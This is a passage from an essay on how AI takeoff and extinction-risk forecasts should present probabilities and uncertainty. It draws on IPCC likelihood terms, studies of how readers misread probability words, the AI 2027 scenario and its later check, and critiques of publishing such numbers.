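"Drawn independently" is also ambiguous unless the report names the parameters drawn. In Forethought's equations, β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, equals p divided by r. Drawing p and r independently therefore produces a correlation of about 0.5 between the logarithms of p and β. This choice is reasonable because Forethought's best evidence is about r, but a reader told only that the draws were independent would miss the correlation.

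### What other fields print

The IPCC gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for probabilities. The main terms are:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC grades its confidence in a finding separately from its probability, on a scale from very low to very high, according to the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Takeoff forecasts would benefit from this second scale. A 58 percent chance of acceleration deserves much less confidence if it comes from a model with guessed inputs than if it comes from a long record of similar events.

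The US agencies that estimated the social cost of carbon in 2010 published tables of percentiles for each model and scenario, and histograms of the pooled draws, as well as the averages and the 95th-percentile value. The draws ran from about −$5,000 to $66,000 a tonne, so the agencies cut the histograms off near the 1st and 99th percentiles and noted the cutoff underneath. Takeoff modellers whose results include a few enormous waiting times could do the same.

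### How readers understand these formats

Words alone are a poor way to report a probability. In the 1950s the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by "serious possibility" in an intelligence estimate they had all approved. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent.

Readers often misinterpret probability words even when a table defines them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to interpret sentences from IPCC reports, in a 2009 study and then in a 2014 study covering 24 countries. Even with the official definitions, people tended to read "very likely" as well below 90 percent and "very unlikely" as well above 10 percent. Printing the numerical range beside the word in each sentence brought their answers closer to the intended meaning. Forethought's "probably (~60%)" similarly puts a number beside the word. In the opening summary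 of the November update, Lifland and colleagues say only that a SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027, which could mean 55 percent or 90 percent.

Readers can misunderstand a percentage when it isn't clear what it refers to. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast meant. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. In the four European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30 percent of the time. A takeoff report should therefore state what each percentage is a percentage of. Writing "in 57 of every 100 simulated futures, AI makes at least three years of progress in one year" takes more words than "57 percent" but is much harder to misunderstand.

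Charts with dots that readers can count also seem to help. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay et al., 2016) tested ways of showing uncertain arrival times on a phone. One was a quantile dotplot, which replaces a smooth curve with a set of equally likely dots, such as 20 dots that each represent a 5 percent chance. People's probability estimates varied somewhat less with dots than with a curve. A 20-dot plot of the date of full automation in Davidson's 2023 simulation would have ten dots by 2043, six between 2043 and 2070, and two between 2070 and 2100. The last two would go in a separate box marked "2100 or later", so that the unfinished runs would be hard to overlook.

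Some forecasters worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this with figures such as unemployment and found that adding a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more. Their figures described the present, though, and nobody knows whether a forecast range of one to thirty years would reduce trust as little.

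### The case for showing a single path

Readers find one sequence of events much easier to follow than a distribution. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* partly because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They made the scenario as concrete and quantitative as they could, accepted that it would show only "one of many possible futures", and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

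A detailed path is also easy to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared *AI 2027* with what had happened. The scenario had forecast that AI would score 85 percent on a test of fixing real software bugs by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5 percent. It had also forecast that OpenAI's revenue would reach an annual rate of $18 billion, and the real figure was about $20 billion. They then used the overall pace to make a new forecast, in which the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's speed. A single outcome is a much weaker test of a distribution, because almost any date falls inside a wide one.

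Comparing real progress with a forecast works only if the curve shown is the one the model produced. An early graph for *AI 2027* showed an incorrect curve. The time horizon of AI coding systems was advancing at 0.66 times the pace expected from that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace expected from a genuine central trajectory.

The larger danger is that a detailed story seems more probable than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

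Writing a scenario one period at a time, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did, can also make it too fast. If authors pick the most likely development at each step and delays have a long tail, they are in effect adding up modes, as cost estimators once did, and the final date will usually be too early.

It helps to state a scenario's percentile. *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post that accompanied the scenario, suggested treating it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". It also explained that the team had kept the date after Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, because 2027 was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Readers needed to know this, but the scenario's title gave only the year. It would be better to publish two or three scenarios at different speeds, each with its percentile on the first page.

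### The case against publishing numbers

Some critics think that any probability gives speculation a false air of science. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the fullest argument, about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify such a number:

- Forecasters can count similar past events, as car insurers do. Nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened.
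- They can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. No such theory exists for technological progress and governance.
- They can ask to be trusted because of their record. But a record on ordinary questions can't show whether someone is good at judging very rare events.

Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another gives the same forecasts except that they never go below 1 percent. Reliably telling which is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion with the more common Brier score. Likewise, no track record will be long enough to show whether a takeoff model's 1 percent chance of an extremely fast takeoff should have been 0.1 percent.

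Published estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on geopolitical questions, gave 0.38 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects individual estimates of catastrophe from around 10 to 99.99 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent but also says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

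Readers then form their own impressions of whether the numbers are high or low. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply that label only to an estimate about a thousand times lower. They also argue that a government should not impose burdensome restrictions on people on the basis of a probability it can't explain to them.

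Their conclusion is narrower than their title might suggest. They ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, not to stop publishing, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the outcome is clearly defined. On that view, a forecast of the Automated Coder is acceptable in principle, since we will soon be able to check it against what happens. Forecasts of what follows full automation are much closer to their extinction example, because no past case resembles that period and the equations are in doubt.

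They also advise giving superforecasters more weight than AI experts. But when Todd compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the last 18 months, he found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. That record gives little reason to trust superforecasters' judgement on takeoff, though it doesn't show who is right about extinction.

Forethought's takeoff paper drew a similar complaint. One reader commented online that the analysis was far more elaborate than its evidence justified. The paper's guess was that fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning might make learning 3 to 30 times more efficient, and the reader asked why the figure could not be 300, or 3 million. The reader feared that people who had not studied the paper closely would take the simulation and the economics as evidence that someone had measured these quantities.

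Davidson agreed that readers could easily overestimate the evidence. He removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as working out exactly how big the explosion would be, and added warnings about guesswork to the introduction and the table of inputs. An earlier draft had more warnings, but reviewers found them excessive. But he would not give up the simulation. He pointed out that the model is four lines of code, and that without it he would have understood less well what his own guesses implied and other people could not have tried theirs.

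In the same discussion, another reader added up the paper's list of possible gains beyond human learning and found that the high end came to 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 given in the draft. Davidson corrected the figure and reran the model with the upper limit for those gains raised from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, from about 15 percent. The chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10 percent.

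The critic was therefore right about the fastest outcomes, which depend heavily on a guess, but the three-year result still holds. Readers could learn this only because Forethought had published its ranges and a working model. A report can also print such a test beside the headline, giving both "18 percent" and the figure that results when the most doubtful input changes.
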